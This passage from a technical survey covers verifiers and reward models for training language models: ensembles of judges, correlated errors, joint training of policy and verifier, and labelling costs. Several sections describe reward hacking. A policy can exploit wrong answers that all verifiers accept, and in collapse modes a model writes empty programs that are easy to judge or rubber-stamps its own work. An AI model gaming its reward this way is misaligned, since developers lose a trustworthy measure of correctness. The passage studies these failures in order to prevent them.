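| Those three and three Gemini models | 6 | 0.89 | 0.44 | 1.88 | 0.900 |
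| All of the above | 11 | 0.78 | 0.19 | 3.83 | 0.915 |

Adding small models to the six frontier judges doubled the number of effective votes, because frontier and small models rarely made the same errors. But the majority vote of the three strongest judges was the most accurate, even though that panel had the fewest effective votes. The formula for effective votes measures how much the panel's average error varies, not how often its majority is right, and more independent votes from weak judges may not help.

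Errors in the benchmark's labels could also inflate the correlation between accurate judges. Suppose three judges each make independent errors on 5% of pairs, and 3% of the reference labels are wrong. The judges would appear to be about 92% accurate, with a correlation of 0.33, because correct answers on the mislabelled pairs would all be marked wrong. Hossain and colleagues found that flipping up to 10% of labels hardly changed the correlation for the open models, but those judges make so many errors that a few bad labels matter less.

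Changing superficial features of a judge did little to make its errors independent. Changing the prompt style did not affect the error correlation on RewardBench. Two judges that differed only in their training seed had a correlation of 0.36–0.39, compared with an average of 0.24 between different models, and adding the second seed raised the effective number of votes by 0.11. This suggests that ensembles built from several copies of one verifier may gain little.

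A low average correlation can also be misleading. Hossain and colleagues simulated failures in a subgroup of judges and found that the measured correlation could fall while the majority became less reliable. This could happen in a panel of five verifiers if three had trained on the same generator and learned the same shortcut. Those three verifiers' errors might look unrelated on that generator's solutions but coincide on a new generator's solutions.

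### Ensembles of correctness verifiers

*Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers* (Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues, 2025) combined 33 reward models and prompted judges to choose among Llama-3.3-70B's solutions to problems with known answers. The verifiers' success rates differed by up to 37.5 points, but a plain average gave them all equal influence. Weights fitted to all the labels beat the plain average by up to 11.2 points, but fitting them on 1% of the labels reduced accuracy by 20.1% on average.

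The Weaver method estimates most of the information it needs from how often verifiers agree. Suppose half the answers are correct, and an acceptance counts as +1 and a rejection as −1. If two verifiers' errors are independent given the true label, the covariance of their verdicts is $(2\pi_1-1)(2\pi_2-1)$, where $\pi_i$ is the balanced accuracy of verifier $i$. Three verifiers with balanced accuracies of 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6 would have pairwise covariances of 0.24, 0.12 and 0.08, and solving the three equations recovers the accuracies without labels.

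Shared errors distort this calculation. If the two weaker verifiers make some of the same mistakes, so that their covariance rises from 0.08 to 0.24, the estimates become 0.67, 0.85 and 0.67. The best verifier now looks worse than the second best, because the calculation treats agreement on a mistake the same as agreement on the truth. To reduce this error, FUSE adjusts each verifier's acceptance threshold until the covariances look more like those of independent verifiers, which it can check without labels.

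Lee and colleagues compared these methods. The table shows the percentage of problems for which each one chose a correct answer. The Llama rows are averages over five benchmarks, and the best single verifier is the one that labels show to have the highest balanced accuracy:

| Generator and problems | Random choice | Best single verifier | Plain average | Weaver | FUSE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
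| Llama-3.1-8B, five benchmarks | 43.4 | 63.1 | 60.1 | 64.3 | 64.4 |
| Llama-3.3-70B, five benchmarks | 63.1 | 74.2 | 77.9 | 81.8 | 81.9 |
| Qwen3-30B, olympiad problems | 53.3 | 59.7 | 63.8 | 62.1 | 63.8 |
| Gemini 3 Pro Preview, Humanity's Last Exam | 52.1 | 53.5 | 51.4 | 51.2 | 54.3 |

The plain average did best relative to the alternatives on the olympiad problems, where the nine verifiers were about equally good and their errors were nearly independent. The formula for effective votes predicts the largest gain under these conditions, though the test has only 123 problems.

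Combining seven verifiers, including GPT-5.2, helped little on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions in many fields. Each of the 649 questions had at least one correct answer among its 50 candidates, yet no method beat a random choice by more than 2.2 points, about one standard error. When verifiers can barely distinguish right from wrong answers, weighting them better helps very little.

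An ensemble's weights can also go out of date. Lee and colleagues tested Weaver on problems from five benchmarks, giving it labels from either all five or only one. With the smaller generator, FUSE's lead over Weaver grew from 4.3 to 6.8 points when the labels came from one benchmark, which they present as an advantage of not relying on labels. With the larger generator, the lead shrank from 3.5 to 2.8 points. In this test, the problems changed between fitting the weights and using them, while the generator stayed the same. Fitting the weights on Llama-3.1-8B's answers and applying them to Llama-3.3-70B's would show whether an ensemble loses accuracy on a new generator, as a single verifier can.

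If a developer trains a small model to imitate an ensemble's scores, the result is again a single learned verifier. Saad-Falcon and colleagues did this with a 400-million-parameter model, which kept 98.7% of the Weaver ensemble's accuracy with a tiny fraction of the compute. Lee and colleagues warn that any such fixed model is vulnerable to distribution shift.

### Which kind of diversity to pay for

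Training on a variety of generators should help most when a verifier relies on a cue that works for some of the available generators but not others. Combining verifiers trained on the same generator won't remove that reliance, because each one probably shares it. Training each verifier on a different generator might, and disagreement between them would then be a useful warning that a new generator's style is affecting the scores. But each verifier would have fewer labels than one trained on the whole mixture, and Fan and colleagues' result suggests that dividing a fixed budget can hurt performance.

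Combining different verifiers should help when each is reasonably accurate and their errors come from different weaknesses. Using a different kind of check may make the errors more independent than using a model from another family, since in each of Kohli's three most correlated pairs, the two judges came from different families. A program that runs tests, like some of Pezeshkpour and Hruschka's checks, could plausibly complement a language model that reads the solution, but both could still miss the same unusual case.

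For reinforcement learning, average correlation matters less than the share of wrong answers that every verifier accepts, since a policy can exploit those answers. For example, consider a panel of three verifiers, each with a TPR of 0.90 and a TNR of 0.70, that accepts an answer only if all three do. With independent errors, the panel's TNR would be 0.97 and its TPR 0.73. If all three instead give the same verdict 44% of the time and judge independently otherwise, the panel's TNR is 0.85, and it accepts more than five times as many wrong answers as it would with independent errors.

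Kohli's nine judges were all wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would all have been wrong on fewer than one. Gupta and Joshi point out that neither of the two judge-aggregation studies they survey tested its methods inside reinforcement learning, where training would reward a policy for finding such cases.

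## Training the verifier alongside the policy, and what it costs

If a policy finds wrong answers that every verifier in a fixed panel accepts, the panel will keep accepting them. Joint training instead keeps updating the verifier on the policy's answers. In each round, the policy writes several solutions to each problem, and a trusted signal, such as an answer key, a set of software tests or a human expert, labels them correct or incorrect. The verifier trains on the labelled solutions and then scores the policy's answers, and the policy trains on those scores.

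Joint training gets new information about correctness only at the labelling step. The gains from Chen and Pan's self-labelled refreshes faded, while PRIME's reward model, which was trained on labels from an answer check, kept improving. The source of the labels therefore strongly affects how well joint training works and largely determines its cost.

### Current and outdated data at an equal budget

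The clearest way to measure the value of current data would be to compare two verifiers trained on the same number of labels, one using the current policy's outputs and the other using older outputs. The shelf-life experiment made this comparison for finished generators, with 70,000 pairs of answers on each side, and training on the newer answers gave an average gain of about 4 points. The evidence is weaker for a policy still in training.

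In *V1*, Singh, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a 4-billion-parameter model to write programs and to compare pairs of its own programs. One version was trained to compare programs it had just written. Another was trained to compare programs the model had written before training began, eight for each problem. Both versions then used the same procedure to choose among 16 candidates, and the first version solved more problems on all three programming benchmarks.

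This comparison doesn't hold the number of labels fixed. The older pool would contain about 192,000 programs if it covered all 24,000 training problems, while the other version kept drawing new ones. The benchmark score also depends on how well each version writes programs, and the two became different generators. Running both verifiers on the same candidates would show how much of the gain came from better judging.

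*Update-Free On-Policy Steering via Verifiers* swapped verifiers between two robot policies and kept the training settings the same. Each verifier had learned from the other policy's attempts at a related task, and neither clearly improved the policy it steered. Singh, Xu and colleagues found a much smaller loss for judges of mathematics, which usually kept at least three quarters of the benefit of training when the generator changed. Robot policies trained on different demonstrations may rarely reach the same positions, which would leave the verifier with little relevant training data.

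*Aletheia* tested the other kind of on-policy training, in which a verifier learns from its own latest verdicts. Verifiers with 1.5 billion parameters did worse than random choice when trained on older verdicts, but this disadvantage shrank as the verifiers got larger. At 7 to 14 billion parameters, using current verdicts made no perceptible difference to how well training on easy problems carried over to hard ones. A developer training a verifier of that size might therefore save money by using older verdicts, but the result doesn't show how old the solutions it judges in training can be.

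### Updating two models in turn

*RL Tango* uses separate 7-billion-parameter models for the policy and verifier. The verifier writes a judgment of each step, then a verdict on the whole solution. It earns a reward when the verdict agrees with the answer key, plus a smaller one for following the format. The steps have no labels, so the step judgments can improve only as a side effect of training for better verdicts.

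The policy earns a reward for a correct final answer and a separate reward for its steps. In a solution with $K$ steps, each step adds $1/K$ if the verifier judges it correct and subtracts $1/K$ if not, so the policy can't earn more just by writing more steps. Under GRPO, a common reinforcement learning algorithm, the weight on the step rewards falls from 0.1 at the start of training to 0.001 by the end. The final-answer reward therefore outweighs the step rewards throughout, and the policy gains less and less from steps that the verifier wrongly judges correct.

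The verifier first trains alone for 40 updates. After that, it gets one update for every three that the policy gets. The table shows the share of problems solved after 200 policy updates, in percent:

| Benchmark | Answer key only | Answer key and verifier |
|---|---|---|
| MATH500 | 74.6 | 81.4 |
| OlympiadBench | 36.9 | 43.9 |
| AMC 2023 | 50.0 | 65.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 13.3 | 20.0 |
| AIME 2025 | 10.0 | 20.0 |

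The doubling on AIME 2025 is a rise from three to six of the 30 problems. The gains on MATH500 and OlympiadBench are better evidence because those sets are larger, and similar gains appeared with two other training algorithms.

Joint training matched the final accuracy of ordinary training after 60 policy updates instead of 200. But the verifier had also taken 60 updates by then, 40 of them in the warm-up, so the fairer comparison is 120 total updates against 200. The verifier also has to write a judgment of every solution the policy produces, which takes more compute.

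An experiment with smaller models tested whether the verifier needs to keep learning. The task was to join the last letters of a list of words, and a program could check every step. With a frozen verifier, the policy made no progress for 20 updates and finished below a policy trained without any verifier. The frozen verifier was inaccurate from the start, and its accuracy shifted only slightly as the policy changed, so most of the harm probably came from using an untrained verifier rather than from the verifier going out of date.

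The jointly trained verifier scored 43.9 on ProcessBench, compared with 32.6 for a prompted model of the same size and family. Training on a changing policy evidently doesn't make a verifier overfit to that policy, though some of ProcessBench's generators are closely related to the policy.

### One model in both roles

A developer can save memory by using one model as both policy and verifier. In V1, tests label each program the model writes, and those labels are used to reward the model both for writing correct programs and for judging pairs of these programs. The verifier needs no extra labels, but its verdicts take compute. Singh, Li and colleagues gave every method eight outputs per problem. Ordinary training used all eight for programs, while V1 used four for programs and four for comparisons.

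V1 wrote half as many programs as the other model but scored 2.7 to 2.9 points higher with a single attempt on two sets of LiveCodeBench problems, and 8.7 points higher on CodeContests. When both models chose among 16 candidates by the same method, V1 led by 3.6 points on LiveCodeBench. Most of that lead already appeared in single attempts, so practice at verification seems to have improved the model's programs more than its ability to choose among them.

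Joint training can also collapse. V1 has the model give each program a score $v$ between 0 and 1, where $y$ is 1 if the program is correct and 0 if it isn't. With a reward of $1-|v-y|$, a verifier that can't yet tell good programs from bad ones gets 0.5 on average whatever it answers, so the reward doesn't push its scores away from the middle of the scale. V1 gives this reward only if the score is within 0.2 of $y$, so a score of 0.5 gets nothing and only scores near 0 or 1 can be rewarded.

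Singh, Li and colleagues describe a second collapse, in which the model writes empty or obviously wrong programs because these are easy to judge. A pair of empty programs earns no programming reward but the full verification reward, and both rewards train the same weights. V1 therefore trains on a pair only if at least one program in it is correct.

The always-yes collapse in *Soft-SVeRL* goes in the other direction, with the policy becoming too generous in judging its own work. The task is to follow instructions such as "write exactly three bullet points". Another model turns each prompt into a checklist in advance, and the policy earns a reward for each item it judges its own response to have met. Without safeguards, the policy's score on IFEval, which tests instruction following with exact rules, fell from 73.9% to 55.1% in 400 updates.

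The method adds three safeguards. First, the model trains on a fixed set of checklist judgments with known labels. Second, it trains on its own recent responses, labelling an item "yes" if at least 75% of its sampled verdicts are "yes" and "no" if at most 37.5% are. With three verdicts, this means all three must be "yes" for a "yes" label, but two "no" verdicts are enough for a "no" label. Third, a penalty discourages "yes" verdicts on responses that failed the checklist as a whole.

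If a response meets four requirements and fails a fifth, the penalty as written also applies to the "yes" verdicts on the four it met. This may explain why the IFEval score was lower with a penalty weight of 0.5 (74.8%) than with 0.1 (75.6%). Adding the policy's recent responses raised the score to 76.3%, and taking eight verdicts per item instead of three raised it to 77.0%. IFEval has 541 prompts, so the gain from recent responses is about four prompts. The full recipe gained about 17 prompts over the starting model, in runs of only 100 updates.

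A stronger frozen verifier worked much better than this. With the same starting policy, a separate 20-billion-parameter model, GPT-OSS-20B, raised the IFEval score to 82.4% after 200 updates and 84.2% after 500 when used as a frozen verifier. A frozen copy of the starting policy, used the same way, left the score at 73.8%. On this task, a developer would gain more from using a stronger verifier than from updating a weak one, at least for the first 500 updates.

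### Learning from worked solutions

A label of "incorrect" doesn't tell a verifier where the mistake is. Mistakes are easier to find with a correct solution to compare against, so Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, run two copies of a model on the same attempt and give one of them, the teacher, a worked solution. The student copy learns to match the teacher's probability distribution over written feedback, and a second loss term rewards correct verdicts. Once trained, the student can check attempts without a worked solution.

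In use, the verifier gives feedback to the generator, which revises its answer for up to 20 rounds. Wu and Raghunathan tested this on mathematics problems that Qwen3-8B usually gets wrong. By the last round, Qwen3-8B had solved 20.6% of them with an untrained verifier and 27.4% with a trained one. Rewarding the verifier solely for correct verdicts helped only a little. On science questions that Qwen3-8B had failed in every earlier attempt, accuracy rose from 2.1% to 21.0% after training on questions of the same kind.

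Training the student to copy the teacher's feedback from finished examples did not improve results on the mathematics problems. Wu and Raghunathan suggest that a student trained this way does poorly once its own wording departs from the teacher's. *Aletheia* found that larger verifiers did not need on-policy learning, so the need for it seems to depend on the training method as well as on size.

A weak-to-strong test used smaller verifiers with the same 8-billion-parameter generator. A trained verifier with 4 billion parameters brought accuracy to 26.4%, almost as high as the full-sized one, and one with 1.7 billion brought it to 21.7%. Smaller verifiers take less compute to run, so these results are encouraging. Although the generator was stronger than the verifiers, the test doesn't measure transfer, because the method trains verifiers on solutions from the same generator they will judge.

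Wu and Raghunathan then froze the verifier and trained the generator with its feedback. They rewarded the generator only if its final answer matched the answer key, so the verifier's judgment was not part of the reward. The generator's first-attempt accuracy, without feedback, rose from 10.7% to 14.7% on the hardest problems and from 36.7% to 47.7% on the next-hardest group, while further ordinary training gave no gain. With this reward, an outdated verifier might give useless advice, but the policy can't learn to exploit its scores.

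Most of this gain didn't depend on the trained verifier. When the generator wrote its own feedback, first-attempt accuracy over both groups rose from 23.7% to 29.8%, versus 31.2% with the trained verifier. After 20 rounds of revision, accuracy was 39.4% with the generator's own feedback and 43.3% with the trained verifier, so the trained verifier was more useful when it was also used at test time.

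### Practising on deliberate errors

The policy in these methods makes mistakes only by accident, but *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (Juneja, Nathani and Wang, 2025) trains a generator to make them on purpose. The generator rewrites a correct step from a worked solution. Its reward is 1 if the new step is wrong and the PRM accepts it, 0 if the step is wrong and the PRM catches it, and −1 if the step is still correct. The PRM's reward is 1 for a right verdict and −1 for a wrong one. As the PRM improves, the generator has to find subtler errors.

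A program labels each rewritten step by comparing it with the original on wording, names, numbers and the order of operations. This takes little compute, but the program may mark a step wrong when the generator has rewritten it in an unusual but valid way. The generator then earns its full reward when the PRM rightly accepts the step, and the PRM learns to reject valid work. Because the generator is rewarded for such cases, it would probably find them.

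Juneja and colleagues report that solvers guided by this PRM were 3.4 points more accurate on average than with the best competing PRM, and 5.3 points more accurate on problems unlike the training set. The average lead is smaller in their main results table, where unweighted averages over the five benchmarks put the four solvers 1.8 to 2.9 points ahead of ReST-MCTS, generally the strongest trained competitor. One printed average also looks like an error. With Gemma-3-27B as the solver, ReST-MCTS beats a prompting method on four of the five benchmarks and trails by 0.9 points on the fifth, yet its printed average is 7.6 points lower.

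"Out of distribution" here refers to the problems, but the result also tests transfer across models, because the PRM was trained on the errors of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and then guided GPT-OSS and Gemma models. The largest solver, GPT-OSS-120B, gained 5.1 points over ReST-MCTS on OlympiadBench, so errors from a small model can help train a verifier for a much larger one.

Forgetting is a particular danger in adversarial training. A PRM trained only on the generator's latest errors might learn to catch missing cases while getting worse at catching sign errors, and the generator could then go back to making sign errors. This cycle could repeat without the PRM ever becoming good at both. Juneja and colleagues therefore train the PRM on half correct steps and half errors from current and past generators. Including past errors slows the PRM's adaptation to the current generator. If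 20 past and present versions supplied equal shares, only 5% of the errors would come from the newest.

Juneja and colleagues also prove that a version of this game converges to an equilibrium, where neither side gains by changing its strategy alone. The proof assumes that each model's probabilities can be adjusted directly. In practice, training adjusts the weights of a neural network, and they don't claim that their training reaches the equilibrium.

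### The price of a refresh

The labelling cost of joint training is the number of refreshes times the number of solutions labelled per refresh times the cost of labelling each solution. *RL Tango*'s schedule has 40 warm-up updates and about 67 later ones. If each update uses 256 problems with five solutions each, all freshly labelled, training the verifier takes about 137,000 labelled solutions.

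If a solution has ten steps, close to the average in PRM800K, and an annotator who earns 40 dollars an hour needs 90 seconds per step, labelling the solution by hand takes 15 minutes and costs 10 dollars. If automatically comparing an answer with a key costs a thousandth of a cent, labelling by hand costs a million times as much.

| Schedule | Labelled solutions | Answer checking (dollars) | Human step labels (dollars) | Annotator hours |
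|---|---|---|---|---|
| 107 updates of 1,280, as in *RL Tango* | 137,000 | 1.37 | 1.4 million | 34,000 |
| Ten refreshes of 5,000 | 50,000 | 0.50 | 500,000 | 12,500 |
| One refresh of 25,000 | 25,000 | 0.25 | 250,000 | 6,250 |
| Ten refreshes of 500 | 5,000 | 0.05 | 50,000 | 1,250 |

These prices are guesses, but even large errors in them would not change the conclusion. With an answer key, labels cost less than the compute needed to generate the solutions. Most developers could not afford to follow *RL Tango*'s schedule with human step labels, and V and colleagues likewise consider manual step labels infeasible. Labeling hard problems would cost more if each solution needed several experts, as with ProcessBench.

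Human labels also take time. With 50 annotators, a refresh of 5,000 solutions takes each annotator 25 working hours, or about three days. Meanwhile, the policy must either wait or keep training against a verifier that is going out of date. Training the verifier itself takes much less time, about 20 minutes in the robotics study.

It is uncertain how many labels each refresh needs, but *SWE-RM* (Shum, Hui and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea. It trained verifiers from scratch to judge software agents' attempts at fixing bugs, with labels from running tests. Choosing among more attempts gave better results when the verifiers were trained on more than 20,000 examples. With fewer than 5,000, accuracy sometimes fell as the number of attempts grew, because each extra attempt was another chance for the verifier to overrate a bad one. Training on more than about 25,000 examples brought little further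 improvement in choosing among attempts.

A verifier that improves best-of-N selection can still be unsuitable for reinforcement learning. Shum and colleagues compared two verifiers that improved best-of-N selection by nearly the same amount, 4.7 and 4.5 points. One supported steady training, while the other made training unstable until it collapsed. The second verifier was worse at separating good attempts from bad ones across the whole range, and its scores predicted the probability of success much less accurately. A developer who checks only best-of-N accuracy after refreshing a verifier could miss these weaknesses.

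### The labelling dilemma

When a task has no answer key or test suite, as with a research argument or a long proof, the developer has to pay experts for every refresh of the verifier, and these are the tasks where a verifier is needed most. Refreshing is cheap where a key or test suite exists, but the developer could then use the key or tests to reward the policy and do without a verifier.

The first half of the dilemma is weaker than it looks, because a verifier can help even when answers can be checked another way. Adding a verifier to an answer key improved *RL Tango*'s policy by 9 points on average. Shum and colleagues report a 3-point gain in reinforcement learning over feedback from tests alone, which can be incomplete and give only a pass or a fail. A verifier can also choose among answers to new problems that have no key. The second half is harder to answer, because all the joint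 methods still depend on some outside evidence of correctness. *RL Tango* uses answer keys, V1 uses tests, and the methods of Wu and Raghunathan and of Juneja and colleagues use worked solutions. *Soft-SVeRL* is meant for tasks without exact checks but still needs some reliable labels.

A few fresh labels may be enough to update a verifier if most of what it has learned still applies. This is plausible for calibration. Shum and colleagues varied the ratio of correct to incorrect training examples while keeping the total fixed. For one generator, the average gap between the verifier's scores and actual success rates ranged from 0.08 to 0.35, but its ability to separate good attempts from bad hardly changed (0.78 to 0.81, where 0.5 is chance). This kind of calibration error comes largely from the ratio of correct to incorrect examples, so a few hundred labels could correct much of it.

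A few labels are less likely to teach a verifier about new kinds of mistake, because useful examples are rare. In the earlier case of a generator with a base rate of 90% and a verifier whose TNR had fallen to 0.3, 8% of accepted answers were wrong. Finding 1,000 of these errors would mean checking about 12,500 accepted answers, which would cost $125,000 at the prices above. In the shelf-life experiment, even an extra training pass over 70,000 new pairs recovered less than half the benefit of full retraining. *Soft-SVeRL* shows that a fixed set of labels can help prevent a collapse over 100 updates, but keeping up with a policy for thousands of updates is much harder.

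Another option is to spend the money on worked solutions instead of labels. A worked solution that takes an expert an hour to write costs 40 dollars, while labelling eight attempts at the same problem costs 80 dollars at every refresh. The teacher in Wu and Raghunathan's method can use the worked solution to criticise attempts by any later policy, so the cost doesn't recur. But the method depends on the teacher's judgment, and access to the correct answer slightly worsened the step labels in *ScalePRM*. The verifier could also learn the answers from repeated refreshes on the same problems, as the judges in the shelf-life experiment seem to have done.

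Finally, a developer could refresh the verifier on problems with answer keys and use it on problems without them. Limited evidence supports this. *RL Tango*'s verifier learned from final answers alone and became better at locating wrong steps. Juneja and colleagues trained their PRM only on mathematics, and it outperformed ReST-MCTS on SciBench's college science problems by 1.7 points with GPT-OSS-120B and 1.2 with GPT-OSS-20B. Wu and Raghunathan's large gains in science aren't evidence for this approach, because they trained a new verifier on science questions.

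These tests move between closely related subjects where answers are easy to check, and none of them tracks a policy while it trains on a subject without checked answers. A developer could run such a test by hiding the answer key to a set of science problems and training the policy on them with only the verifier's scores as reward, while regularly updating the verifier on mathematics. The developer could then use the hidden key to measure whether the verifier stayed accurate on the policy's science answers.
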